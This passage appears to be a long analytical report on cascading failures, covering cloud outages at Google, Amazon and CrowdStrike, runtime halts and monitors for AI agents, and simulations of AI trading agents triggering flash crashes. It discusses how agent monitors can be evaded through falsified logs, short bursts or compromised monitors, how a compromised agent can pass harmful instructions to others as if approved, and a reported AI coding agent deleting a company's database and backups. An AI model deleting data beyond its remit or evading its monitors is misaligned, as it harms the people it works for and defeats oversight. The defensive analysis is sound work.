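Huang and colleagues found 22 such failures at 11 organisations, including at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service over a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the 22, and one failure at IBM lasted over three days. Operators shed load directly in more than 55 percent of cases. That figure is weaker evidence for load shedding than it seems, because the researchers used load shedding as one sign of a metastable failure when they searched for cases. But their model also supports shedding load, since recovery in it requires either less load or more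 capacity.

Limits on retries do not stop every feedback loop. Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second, and 90 percent of requests are handled by a cache, a fast store of recent answers. Together they can serve 3,000 requests a second. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 reach the database, which answers too late to be useful, so the cache never refills. Operators could break the loop by admitting only about 300 requests a second until the cache refills. At Twitter, long queues filled a service's memory, and clearing memory slowed the service, which made the queues longer. During a load test, the success rate stopped falling only after engineers had reduced the load enough.

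The surest protection is spare capacity. One database cluster in the survey ran at 10 to 30 percent of capacity and recovered by itself from a severe disturbance. But few companies want to pay for machines that sit mostly idle. Charapko argues in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* that operators can accept some vulnerability to avoid that expense, provided they understand the vulnerability and protect the weakest components. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) uses queueing models and simulations to predict when a service is vulnerable, which helps with feedback loops that engineers already know about. Bronson and colleagues considered protection against unknown loops an open problem.

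### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google's cloud outage of June 2025 began in Service Control, the software that checks that each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (Ventrata, 2025) reproduces Google's incident report, which traces the fault to code added on 29 May. The region-by-region rollout caused no failures because no existing policy used the code.

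At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, somebody added a policy with blank fields. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed in every region, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. They had the new code's emergency off switch ready after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In the large Iowa region, us-central1, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all needed. The program lacked random, lengthening delays between retries, so engineers had to limit by hand how many copies could start at once. They also sent some traffic to other databases. The region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover.

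Some products took longer to clear their backlogs, and Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) reports that the whole incident lasted 7 hours 27 minutes. BTW Media's *One Policy, Every Region* reports that servers customers were already running did not fail directly, because Service Control handles requests to Google's management systems. But Google's public status page depended on the failed systems, so Google posted its first notice about an hour late.

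Google has promised to make Service Control "fail open", which means that requests go through when a check breaks. This would have prevented most of the disruption. But if a quota check broke, the quota would no longer apply, and the servers behind it could receive more requests than they can handle. Failing open would also be a poor choice for checks on who may see private data.

### Amazon Web Services, 20 October 2025

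Amazon's outage is a clearer case of an overload that outlasted its cause. It began late on 19 October, Pacific time, in the company's Northern Virginia region, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. DynamoDB is a database that many other Amazon services use, and programs find it through a record of its network addresses. Several copies of an automatic program keep that record current. One copy, running unusually late, overwrote a new list of addresses with an old one. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the last one, but that check was out of date by the time it wrote the list. A second copy, clearing away old lists, then deleted the one now in use. This left the record empty, and the automation could not repair it.

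| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The address record becomes empty |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the record, but the system that manages Amazon's physical servers cannot clear its backlog |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers throttle incoming work and begin restarting the management system |
| 5:28 a.m. | Customers can start new virtual servers again, but a second backlog soon delays their network connections |
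| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off an automatic safeguard that is removing healthy equipment |
| 11:23 a.m. | Engineers begin to relax the throttles |
| 1:50 p.m. | New servers start normally |
| 2:20 p.m. | The main disruption ends |

The original fault lasted 2 hours 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. The management system has to renew its lease on each physical server every few minutes, and leases had been expiring while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, there were so many leases to renew that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it.

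The system had been stuck for almost two hours when Amazon's engineers, after trying several other measures, throttled incoming work and restarted machines to empty the queues. It recovered 74 minutes later. Because they did both at once, the timing doesn't show how much each helped, but restarts alone might have let the queues fill again. The throttle meant that customers trying to start servers kept getting "request limit exceeded" errors. Elsewhere, Amazon slowed background jobs so that requests with someone waiting for an answer could go first.

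The safeguard that engineers switched off at 9:36 resembles a circuit breaker. It tests the equipment that distributes traffic among servers and removes any that seems to have failed. That morning it was testing new servers before their network connections were ready, so healthy equipment failed one test, passed the next and failed again. These changes overloaded the testing system, which then took working capacity out of service in bulk. As with the relays in Ohio in 2003, each false trip left the remaining equipment with more load. AWS is adding one limit on how much capacity the safeguard can remove and another that slows incoming work when a queue grows long.

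### Dividing customers into cells

A rate limit reduces the load on a shared system, but all customers still depend on that system. Some companies therefore divide a service into cells. Each cell is a complete copy of the service, with its own servers and databases, and serves a fixed group of customers. If customers are split equally among 20 cells, a fault that stays within one cell affects 5 percent of them.

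A cheaper variation gives customers overlapping sets of servers. Eight servers form 28 different pairs. If each customer uses one pair, and one customer's faulty requests crash both of its servers, only about 1 in 28 customers loses all service, compared with 1 in 4 if the servers were split into four fixed pairs. Customers who share just one of the crashed servers can still use their other one, if it can take the extra load and their programs retry there.

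As with any permanent separation, a busy cell can't borrow capacity from a quiet one. Cells also need separate data and controls, not just separate machines. Google's regions each had their own copy of Service Control and its database, but the databases copied the bad policy to each other in seconds. Amazon's regions held up better, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies. But for about an hour and a half, customers anywhere in the world who used one common type of login could not run queries on Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, because that login relied on a system in Northern Virginia.

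### Releasing updates in stages

A faulty software update can still hit every cell at once. Staged release limits the damage by updating machines at different times. The company first sends the update to a small test group, often called a canary, and waits. It moves on to larger groups only if nothing breaks.

In July 2024, CrowdStrike, a US security company, had such a process for its main software but not for the small files the software uses to detect new attack methods. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July it sent out a faulty file that crashed Windows computers. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), but computers that had already crashed still needed repair. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1 percent of Windows computers,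 but many of them ran critical services.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a new type of file that could specify 21 values to check, when the software supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted anything in the 21st position, so the software never tried to read it. The July file required a particular value there, and the software read past the end of its list and crashed the computer. A validation program had approved the file because it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values. It took until 29 July for about 99 percent of the usual number of Windows machines to be back online.

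Google's outage followed the same pattern. In both cases the company released the code gradually, but this gave no protection because the flaw in it lay dormant. Later, the company sent a small piece of data everywhere at once, which activated the flaw. Both companies have since promised to release such data gradually as well.

If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1 percent of the machines it eventually hit, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. This assumes that someone would have noticed the crashes in time to stop the release, which is likely but not certain. A crashed computer goes offline without sending an error report. The number of CrowdStrike's sensors online normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so the company could miss the loss of a 1 percent test group unless it watched that group separately. A staged release also can't catch a flaw that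 stays hidden longer than the company waits between stages, such as one that appears only on a certain date.

### When an update is urgent

CrowdStrike said it sent these files out separately to respond to new threats at "operational speed". Releasing an update in stages leaves some computers exposed for longer while they wait for protection, even when nothing is wrong with the update.

Suppose attackers are breaking into 2,000 unprotected machines an hour, and releasing an update in stages takes five hours. The delay lets them into as many as 10,000 machines. Suppose also that 1 update in 1,000 is faulty and would crash 8.5 million machines if released everywhere at once. Immediate release then crashes 8,500 machines on average, slightly fewer than attackers could break into during the delay. But its worst case is 8.5 million crashed machines, compared with about 95,000 crashed or broken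 into if the update goes to a 1 percent test group first. A company that compared only the averages would choose immediate release despite its far larger worst case.

Shorter stages can avoid much of this conflict. If the company waits 20 minutes after reaching 1 percent of machines and again after reaching 10 percent, the delay exposes about 1,300 machines, and staging is better on average as well as in the worst case. Twenty minutes is enough to detect a flaw that crashes computers almost immediately, as CrowdStrike's did, but not one that slowly corrupts data. For routine updates, when no attack is under way, a company can wait days.

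## What can an automatic halt do when AI acts faster than people?

A 20-minute wait between the stages of a software release gives people time to notice crashed computers. An AI agent, a system that takes actions through software tools without a person approving each step, can do serious damage in much less time. A halt can contain such an agent only if it takes effect before the harm becomes unavoidable, which means that

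detection time + reaction time < escape time.

In an invented example, a bank's trading agent begins to borrow too much and will pass the bank's limit in 10 seconds. A monitor detects the change in 2 seconds, and an automatic rule blocks further borrowing 1 second later, 7 seconds before the agent would have passed the limit. A person who needs 5 minutes to read an alert and act would be almost 5 minutes too late. The halt therefore has to be automatic, though people can still set the threshold beforehand and decide when the agent may restart.

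*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) presents a mathematical theory built around this condition. Nagaraj and Lee both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the preliminary monograph gives their own views, and its numbers illustrate the theory rather than describe any real system. They divide the chance that an agent leaves its permitted range into three parts. First, ordinary random variation may carry the agent over a limit when nothing is wrong, which only a wider margin prevents. Second, the agent may misbehave and cross the limit before a halt takes effect. Third, it may take a single irreversible action without warning.

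The timing condition governs the second part. In the monograph, the average detection time is

Δ × (½ + ln(1/α)/*I*),

where Δ is the interval between checks, α is the false-alarm level the operator will tolerate, and *I* measures how much evidence each check provides. In one example, a monitor checks a trading agent every 0.1 seconds, with α at 1 in 1,000 and *I* at 0.2. Detection takes about 3.5 seconds and the reaction another 0.05, while the agent needs 20 seconds to reach its limit. If the monitor checks only every 30 seconds, detection takes more than 17 minutes by the same formula. Fewer false trips also cost time. Lowering α to 1 in a million doubles the detection time to about 7 seconds.

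A halt has to take much less time than the average escape, because some drifts run faster than average. Suppose an agent moves toward a limit 10 units away at an average of 1 unit a second, with random movements of about 1 unit in a typical second, so that it reaches the limit in 10 seconds on average. By Nagaraj and Lee's formula, a halt that takes 8 seconds comes too late in about 29 percent of cases, and one that takes 3 seconds comes too late in about one case in 24,000.

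What the monitor measures also matters. If an automatic control is already holding down the agent's borrowing, the borrowing figures look normal even when there is a problem. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend monitoring what the agent attempts, including the orders that a control blocks. Even this can fail if the agent misbehaves in short bursts, because a monitor that needs 3.5 seconds of evidence may never trigger if each burst lasts two seconds.

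### When monitors share a blind spot

An operator might try to speed up detection by adding monitors. If *N* monitors each make errors with variance σ², and any two monitors' errors have correlation *r*, the variance of their average is

σ² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*).

When the errors are independent, *r* is zero and ten monitors cut the variance by 90 percent. When *r* is 0.5, ten monitors cut it by 45 percent, and no number of monitors can cut it by more than half. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of five monitors that all read the same activity log, so anyone who falsifies the log defeats all five.

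Buying monitors from different companies may not help much. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast the answers to 568 questions, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If three monitors had errors that similar, averaging their outputs would reduce the error variance by 15 percent, compared with 67 percent if their errors were independent. This is only an illustration, since the models are old and forecasting is a different task from monitoring. The correlation also overstates how much the models' reasoning has in common, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

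However, other tests also suggest that different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, so using better models may not make monitoring more independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a vote could not identify which. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

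Contradictions between models can reveal errors, but agreement is weak evidence that they are right. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that an internally consistent shared error leaves no contradiction to find.

Some misbehaviour may be invisible to every monitor. Suppose each monitor counts how many files a coding agent deletes, but not which ones. If the agent switches from deleting scratch files to deleting the company's main code at the same rate, it triggers none of them. Adding one monitor that records which files are deleted would help, but checking more often or adding copies of the same monitor would not.

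An attacker may also take over a monitor. One false report can move an average by any amount, whereas the median stays close to the truth as long as fewer than half the monitors are compromised. But the median is noisier, and Nagaraj and Lee calculate that using it makes detection take about 57 percent longer, or about 5.5 seconds instead of 3.5 in their trading example.

### A shared model as a common shock

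If many agents run on the same AI model, a flaw in that model can affect all of them at once. Nagaraj and Lee write each agent's loss as

loss of agent *k* = *J* + ξ*ₖ*,

where *J* is a shock that strikes every agent and ξ*ₖ* is that agent's own loss. As the number of agents grows, their own losses average out, but *J* does not.

In the example, the agents' own losses average 0.15 units. A common shock has a 3 percent chance of occurring and adds 1 unit to every agent's loss, so the expected loss per agent is 0.18. The tail measure is the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases. With many agents, the shock occurs in three-fifths of those cases, so the measure is 0.15 + 3/5, or 0.75, whether the operator runs a thousand agents or a million. Without the common shock, it would fall to 0.15.

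Using a second model helps, but less than one might expect. Suppose half the agents move to a second model, whose shocks are independent of the first model's and equally likely. The chance that every agent suffers a shock in the same period falls from 3 percent to 0.09 percent, but the chance that at least half of them do rises from 3 percent to almost 6. The average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases falls only to about 0.66. The benefit is smaller still if the two models share flaws.

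A fault that several agents share can also shorten the escape time. If one faulty agent would use up a bank's borrowing limit in 10 seconds, ten agents with the same fault and a shared limit would use it up in 1 second. A halt that takes 3 seconds to work would contain one agent but would be too late for ten, and the bank would not have discovered this by testing agents one at a time.

Agents on different models can still fail together if they respond to one another. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, the agents share no model, but each adds to its own loss a fraction λ of the other agents' average loss. The average loss across all agents is then 0.15/(1 − λ). If λ rises from 0.1 in calm conditions to 0.6 in a crisis, that average more than doubles, from 0.17 to 0.38. This increase depends on λ rising, and Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents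 follow one another more under stress.

### Keeping a compromise from spreading

A fault can also start in one agent and spread. If each agent has links to *c* others on average, and a compromise crosses each link with probability *q*, the rate of spread is *cq*, which is *n* in the branching model. Below 1, outbreaks stay small. Above 1, an outbreak that takes hold reaches a share *S* of all agents, where

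*S* = 1 − e^(−*cqS*).

When *cq* is 2, *S* is about 80 percent. Dividing the agents into four unconnected groups limits an outbreak that starts in one of them to a quarter of that, or 20 percent of all agents. Operators can also lower *q* by using different models, so that an attack that works on one is less likely to work on the next. The 20 percent limit fails if an attacker starts an outbreak in every group at once.

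AI agents add another route for a compromise to spread, because they can send each other instructions in ordinary language. A compromised agent might present a harmful request as though a manager had approved it, and the recipient would then carry it out with its own valid permissions. Suppose each agent has technical links to eight others and can send messages to four, and a compromise crosses either kind of link with probability 10 percent. Through technical links alone, each compromised agent would compromise an average of 0.8 others, which looks safe because it is below 1. Nagaraj and Lee add 0.4 for messages to get 1.2, and an outbreak that takes hold then reaches 31 percent of the agents.

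Adding the two rates assumes that an agent persuaded by a message can also spread the technical compromise. If it can only pass on the message, the larger rate determines whether large outbreaks occur, and that rate, 0.8, is below the threshold. In either case, separating the agents' networks and passwords does not limit an outbreak that can spread by messages alone. The operator has to restrict which agents can write to each other, or make them check where an instruction came from.

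### An event that no halt can catch

The monograph's most striking result concerns the sudden irreversible action. Let *L* be the hazard, the average rate at which such actions occur. If the hazard is constant, the chance of getting through a period *T* without one is e^(−*LT*), so the chance of at least one is

1 − exp(−*LT*).

With a hazard of 0.01 a year, the chance over ten years is 9.5 percent. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that nothing the operator does while the agent is running changes this figure, including adding monitors, checking more often or lowering the threshold for a halt. Only changes made before the agent starts can reduce it. If one dangerous permission accounts for half the hazard, removing that permission lowers *L* to 0.005 and the ten-year chance to 4.9 percent.

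Halving the annual hazard from 1 percent to 0.5 percent lowers the chance of the event over a century from 63 percent to 39 percent. To rule the event out, the operator has to make the action that causes it impossible.

### What the result depends on

Nagaraj and Lee's conclusion follows almost directly from their assumption that the hazard depends only on which actions are available to the agent, and that no control can change it while the agent is running. Their simulation also gave the same probability for every monitoring arrangement, but no other result was possible because, as they acknowledge, it drew the time of the event independently of the monitors.

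The assumption is reasonable when an action finishes at once and nothing unusual comes before it. If an agent sends an irreversible payment, the payment itself may be the first sign of trouble. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) makes the same point about software monitors, whose findings can guide later reactions but cannot prevent an action that has already been taken.

Many failures give some warning. Suppose a faulty agent behaves strangely from the start and sends an irrecoverable payment every 100 seconds on average. The chance that it has already sent one is 95 percent if a person stops it after 5 minutes, but 3 percent if an automatic halt stops it after 3 seconds. Nagaraj and Lee consider a hazard that rises when an agent misbehaves, but they keep their conclusion by assuming that runtime controls cannot end the misbehaviour, although shutting down the agent would.

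The formula also gives the chance of at least one event, which is the right measure if a single event is a catastrophe. If losses build up over many actions, a halt can limit the total even though it cannot undo the first loss. An agent that wrongly sends $10,000 every second loses about $30,000 if it is halted after 3 seconds and $3 million if it is halted after 5 minutes. Knight Capital's losses in 2012 built up this way over 45 minutes.

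Operators can also delay an action's effect. A bank could hold each payment in escrow for ten minutes, so that a person who needs five minutes to respond can still cancel it. Nagaraj and Lee agree that such a delay makes the hazard partly controllable, but they classify it as prevention because someone has to build it in beforehand. They classify limits that block an oversized order before it reaches the market as prevention for the same reason. Their argument therefore shows that monitoring payments requires a delay or a check before they become final, not that monitoring them is useless.

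A deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, shows how much depends on the system around an AI agent. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the founder's account that an agent erased the company's main database and its backups with a single request. The outage lasted 30 hours. Nobody could have been expected to notice and respond in nine seconds. The cloud provider at first indicated that it could not recover the data, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that it later did, and that it extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours to more cases. Customers can cancel a deletion covered by the policy during those two days.

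Delays hold up every legitimate action too, and they achieve little if nobody checks what is waiting. Suppose a company's agents send 100,000 payments a day and an automatic check flags 1 percent of them. At five minutes each, reviewing the 1,000 flagged payments takes about 83 hours of work a day.

A check can also approve a harmful action. If it independently catches 90 percent of harmful actions, a hazard of 0.01 a year falls to 0.001, and the chance of an accident within ten years falls from 9.5 to 1 percent. The benefit is smaller if the check runs on the agent's own model and has the same blind spots. Checks can also go out of date. Amazon's outage in October 2025 began partly because a program acted on an outdated check. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that cancels its approval of a payment if the details change, and checks again just before sending it.

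### Halt, delay or remove

These arguments lead to a rule for choosing a control.

| Kind of action | Example | Control | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, and slow enough for a halt | Borrowing that reaches its limit in 10 seconds, when a halt takes 3 | Halt automatically, then undo the damage | Misbehaviour that no monitor can detect |
| Reversible, but too fast for a halt | Deleting a database in one request, when a copy survives | Delay the point at which the action becomes final | Harm that nobody notices before the delay ends |
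| Irreversible | Publishing private data | Remove the permission, or require approval beforehand | Harmful actions that the approver lets through |

Other proposals make similar distinctions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that actions that are harder to repair need more evidence and independent review before they go ahead. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists interruptibility separately from "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the permissions it needs. An agent with a reliable off switch can still have a permission that makes the switch useless.

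Applying the rule requires knowing what someone can undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state, the person or system responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Deleting a sent message fails the last condition if somebody has already read it. Even a good backup becomes less useful with time, because restoring a whole file also erases any work a colleague has added since.

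Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that AI agents can use into five classes by how recoverable their effects are, and put 21.5 percent in the least recoverable class. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, the new ratings matched the old ones for only 75 tools and put 67 in a less recoverable class. When ratings disagree this often, it is safer to treat an unclassified action as irreversible by default, as Waghmare and Sufi's software does.

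The same action can also belong in different rows at different times. Sending a web request is usually harmless, but after an agent has read private files, it could send their contents to an outsider. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore moves web requests into the least recoverable class once the agent has read data, unless the operator has approved the destination. They applied this rule to recordings of earlier agent runs, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. The rule would have required approval before all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or changes data. All 11 extra cases depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. Across 1,209 runs with no attack, the rule would have required approval 1,904 times, or about three times for every two runs. That was only nine more than under the simpler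 rule.

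## Would trading halts contain AI trading agents?

An AI agent that sells 300 shares by mistake can usually buy them back at a small loss. The danger to a market comes from hundreds of agents making the same sale within minutes, so the risk depends on how many agents trade and how similarly they behave.

Most professional firms don't yet let AI agents trade on their own. Breeden said in *Agents of change* (2026), a Bank of England speech on 30 June, that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, and cited a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, a practitioners' body. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said on 16 November that autonomous trading with generative AI was not yet widespread, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

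Small investors may be adopting AI trading agents faster. By September 2026 the US brokerage Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading through AI agents (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*). The count doesn't show how much money these accounts hold or how often the agents trade.

### Do AI traders act alike?

Traders can move together because they copy one another or because each independently reaches the same conclusion. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested for copying by repeating, using language models, an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London.

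In the experiment, an asset turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Eight traders act in turn. Each sees the price, the earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time. Traders who buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one add information to the market, while those who follow the majority regardless of their signal are herding.

The models followed their signals in 61 percent of decisions in one version of the experiment and 97 percent in another, compared with 46 and 51 percent for the professionals. They made the same trade regardless of the signal in at most 9 percent of decisions, compared with about 20 percent for people, and in those cases they traded against the majority.

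Part of this independence was a mistake. The agents often valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, and ignored what other people's trades had revealed. In one round, four sales had helped push the price down to 15.52. An agent with a bad signal bought anyway, because 15.52 was less than 30.

In the second version of the experiment, Hansen and Lee also told the agents when following the crowd would be profitable, and the agents herded in 47 percent of decisions, up from none. A firm could cause the same herding by tuning its agents for profit. The four models are now old, though, and newer ones may reason better about other traders.

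The private signals also make the experiment a poor guide to a common shock. Real agents often read the same news, and if they all interpret it the same way, they will sell together even if they never copy each other. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured this by giving seven models the same 64 market situations. They removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and compared what remained across all 21 pairs of models.

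Pairs of models that scored higher on general tests of ability made more strongly correlated decisions, while coming from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging the decisions of any number of such models would remove only about half the variance of a single model's decisions. The same limit applies to monitors with correlated errors, and it suggests that requiring traders to use models from several companies would help less than regulators might hope. The link with ability is less certain than a sample of 21 pairs would suggest, because six of the pairs include the same unusual model.

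Ross and colleagues then put agents into a simulated market where the true value of a share jumped from $100 to $120 and later dropped to $90. As agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price stayed closer to the true value, because the agents acted alike and were right.

In another test, every agent received eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed estimate of the share's value was 25 to 30 percent too high. In a market of only agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The comments also told the agents to use the lower figure, so the test partly measured obedience. But it shows that the same agents can steady a market or destabilise it, depending on whether the information they all receive is accurate.

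### A market with 400 agents

Wang and Saxena tested whether safeguards could stop such agents from causing a crash. They first asked three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, how they would trade a holding of 300 shares in 108 situations. Half of the situations included an unconfirmed report that the company was under investigation. When the report was included, the DeepSeek and Google models sold every time and the OpenAI model sold 77 percent of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding.

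Without the report, the models differed. The OpenAI model never traded. The DeepSeek model tended to sell after large falls if its holding was already losing money. The Google model sometimes bought and sometimes sold after a fall.

The researchers then built a market for one share, worth $100, and ran it second by second for an hour.

- Value traders buy when the price is below $100, at a rate of 80 shares a second for each dollar of difference.
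- Each share sold lowers the price by $0.0004, and by up to five times as much when prices have been volatile.
- Each agent holds 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes, at its own point in the cycle. It buys or sells with the probabilities measured for one of the three models, and when it sells, it sells everything in one order.

Under these rules, selling the same number of shares in less time pushes the price lower. If someone sells 200 shares a second, the price settles about $2.50 below the shares' true value, because at that price value traders buy 200 a second.

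The market faced three shocks. In the first, a false report reached nearly all the agents. In the second, an outside investor sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, a sale that lowers the price by 2.6 percent when no agents are present. In the third, an investor sold 220,000 shares over five minutes, which causes a fall of 9.2 percent, about the size of the 2010 flash crash. Wang and Saxena defined a flash crash as a fall to at least 5 percent below the true value within the hour.

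The false report caused a crash in 2 percent of runs with 100 agents behaving like the DeepSeek model, in 92 percent with 200, and in every run with 300 or more. Four hundred agents hold 120,000 shares, as many as the outside investor sells in the second shock, but they sell within about four minutes rather than ten. At that rate the price would drop by almost $6 even if the orders arrived evenly. They arrive in blocks of 300 in an increasingly volatile market, which probably explains why the average fall was 9.6 percent.

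The agents could also cause a crash without a false report. When the outside investor sold 120,000 shares, 300 DeepSeek agents turned a harmless dip into a crash in 94 percent of runs, because they sold once they were losing money. In the branching model, their sales raised *n*.

### What each safeguard stopped

The researchers tested the exchange's price band and three safeguards that apply only to the agents.

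The first is a ten-minute freeze on new orders. It starts when the price falls by more than three times its usual one-minute variation within a single minute. A simple program triggers it without waiting for a language model, which might take four minutes to decide.

The second safeguard limits each agent to 300 shares and requires it to stop trading once it has lost 3 percent of the value of a full position. The third safeguard requires a second source to confirm a report before an agent acts on it.

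The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 agents behaving like the DeepSeek model, as a percentage of the true value.

| Safeguard | False report | 120,000 shares sold | 220,000 shares sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Exchange price band | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Position and loss limits | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Confirmation from a second source | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Ten-minute freeze | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
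| Freeze and limits | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| *No agents in the market* | *0.1* | *2.6* | *9.2* |

The price band did little to limit the fall in price. After the false report, it never paused trading in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the agents sold over about four minutes and the five-minute average that sets the band fell along with the price. In the largest shock, trading paused about twice per run, but the agents' orders waited in a queue during each pause, and the price still fell much further than it would have without agents.

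Position and loss limits worked well against the two waves of outside selling, because losing agents stopped trading before they deepened the fall. The limits were weaker against the false report, because agents sold before they had lost anything, and 6 percent of runs still crashed. Confirmation was weaker against the outside selling, since it did nothing about agents that sell in response to falling prices. It can also fail if a second outlet repeats the first one's mistake. When confirmation failed for half of the 400 agents, 88 percent of runs crashed, but adding the freeze and the limits prevented every crash.

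Of the single safeguards, the freeze did best overall. It removed all of the agents' effect on the two waves of outside selling and about nine-tenths of their effect after the false report. But it stopped only the agents' orders, so it could limit what they added to a crash but not the crash itself. In the crash that started outside the agents, the outside investor kept selling and the price still fell 9.2 percent.

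The loss limit became dangerous when agents sold their shares after a 3 percent loss instead of just stopping. The price then more than halved in 400 of 450 shocks, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past the limit. The freeze couldn't help because these sales bypassed it. The Chicago futures exchange's five-second pause is meant to interrupt this kind of cascade.

Faster agents also caused larger falls. When the agents decided every minute instead of every four, the largest shock led to a 35.9 percent fall, but with the freeze and the limits the fall stayed at 9.2 percent. Variety among the agents gave only limited protection. After the false report, a mixture of the three models crashed the market about as often as a single model did. Giving each agent its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes cut the share of runs that crashed to 13 percent with 400 agents, but with 600 agents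 the share was back up to 97 percent.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

The agents mostly acted from a table of probabilities, which might have missed how a model reacts to a crash as it happens. Wang and Saxena checked this by having the OpenAI model make each decision live in 15 runs after the false report. The market crashed in 14 of them, the same number as with the table.

The value traders are a bigger problem because they always know the true value and never stop buying, so every fall caused by the agents ends in a recovery. In 2010, by contrast, many of the firms that normally buy had withdrawn. Halving the number of value traders made the agents' effect much worse. The freeze and the limits still removed nearly all of that effect, but none of the runs included a case where the other buyers leave altogether.

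A freeze on agents might itself cause such a withdrawal. In the market that Ross and colleagues built, agents with accurate information brought the price back to its true value. If agents came to do much of the buying in real markets, freezing them all after a sharp fall would remove buyers when sellers most needed them. The private limits that led trading firms to stop buying in 2010 had this effect. A trigger based only on price would freeze agents that are correcting a mistake along with those that are spreading it.

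The freeze was also very sensitive. In the simulation, a fall of less than 20 cents in a minute triggers it, and selling one agent's 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents, so two sales in quick succession could set it off. In an hour with no shock, it fired an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with agents behaving like the Google model. Each freeze lasts ten minutes, so the agents behaving like the Google model would be frozen for about 24 minutes of every hour. Raising the trigger from three to five times the usual variation cut the averages to 0.2 and 1.5. Combined with the position and loss limits, this less sensitive freeze still kept the average deepest fall in each shock within 1.5 percentage points of its level without agents.

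Wang and Saxena tested whether freezing agents hurts their owners when bad news is true by lowering the share's true value by 8 percent. Without safeguards, the agents pushed the price a further 9.6 to 11.1 percent below the new value, and their owners did worse than if they had kept their shares. With the freeze and the limits, the price settled almost exactly at the new value. This supports freezing agents after a single piece of news that other traders quickly understand. It is weaker evidence about a company whose value declines over days, where an investor could lose money during each freeze.

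The number of agents needed for a crash also depends on the size of the market. In a market five times as deep, a crash took about 1,500 agents. That is only 1 percent of Robinhood's agent accounts, but those agents would all have to hold the same stock and follow the same model. No published figure shows how often that happens.

Finally, every simulated agent had the safeguard. If only 600 of 800 agents had a freeze, the other 200 would be enough to cause a crash, since 200 unprotected agents caused one in 92 percent of runs. Brokers therefore have a reason to apply the freeze to every agent account instead of leaving it to developers. In the released code of seven academic trading agents, Wang and Saxena found no position or loss limit that operated outside the language model. US rules already require brokers to block orders that exceed credit or capital limits, but a customer selling 300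 shares they already own is unlikely to exceed either.

### Could agents learn to sell before a halt?

Agents in these experiments were not told that a halt was possible, so the experiments could not test for a magnet effect, in which traders sell early to avoid a halt. Any claim about whether AI agents would do this is an inference.

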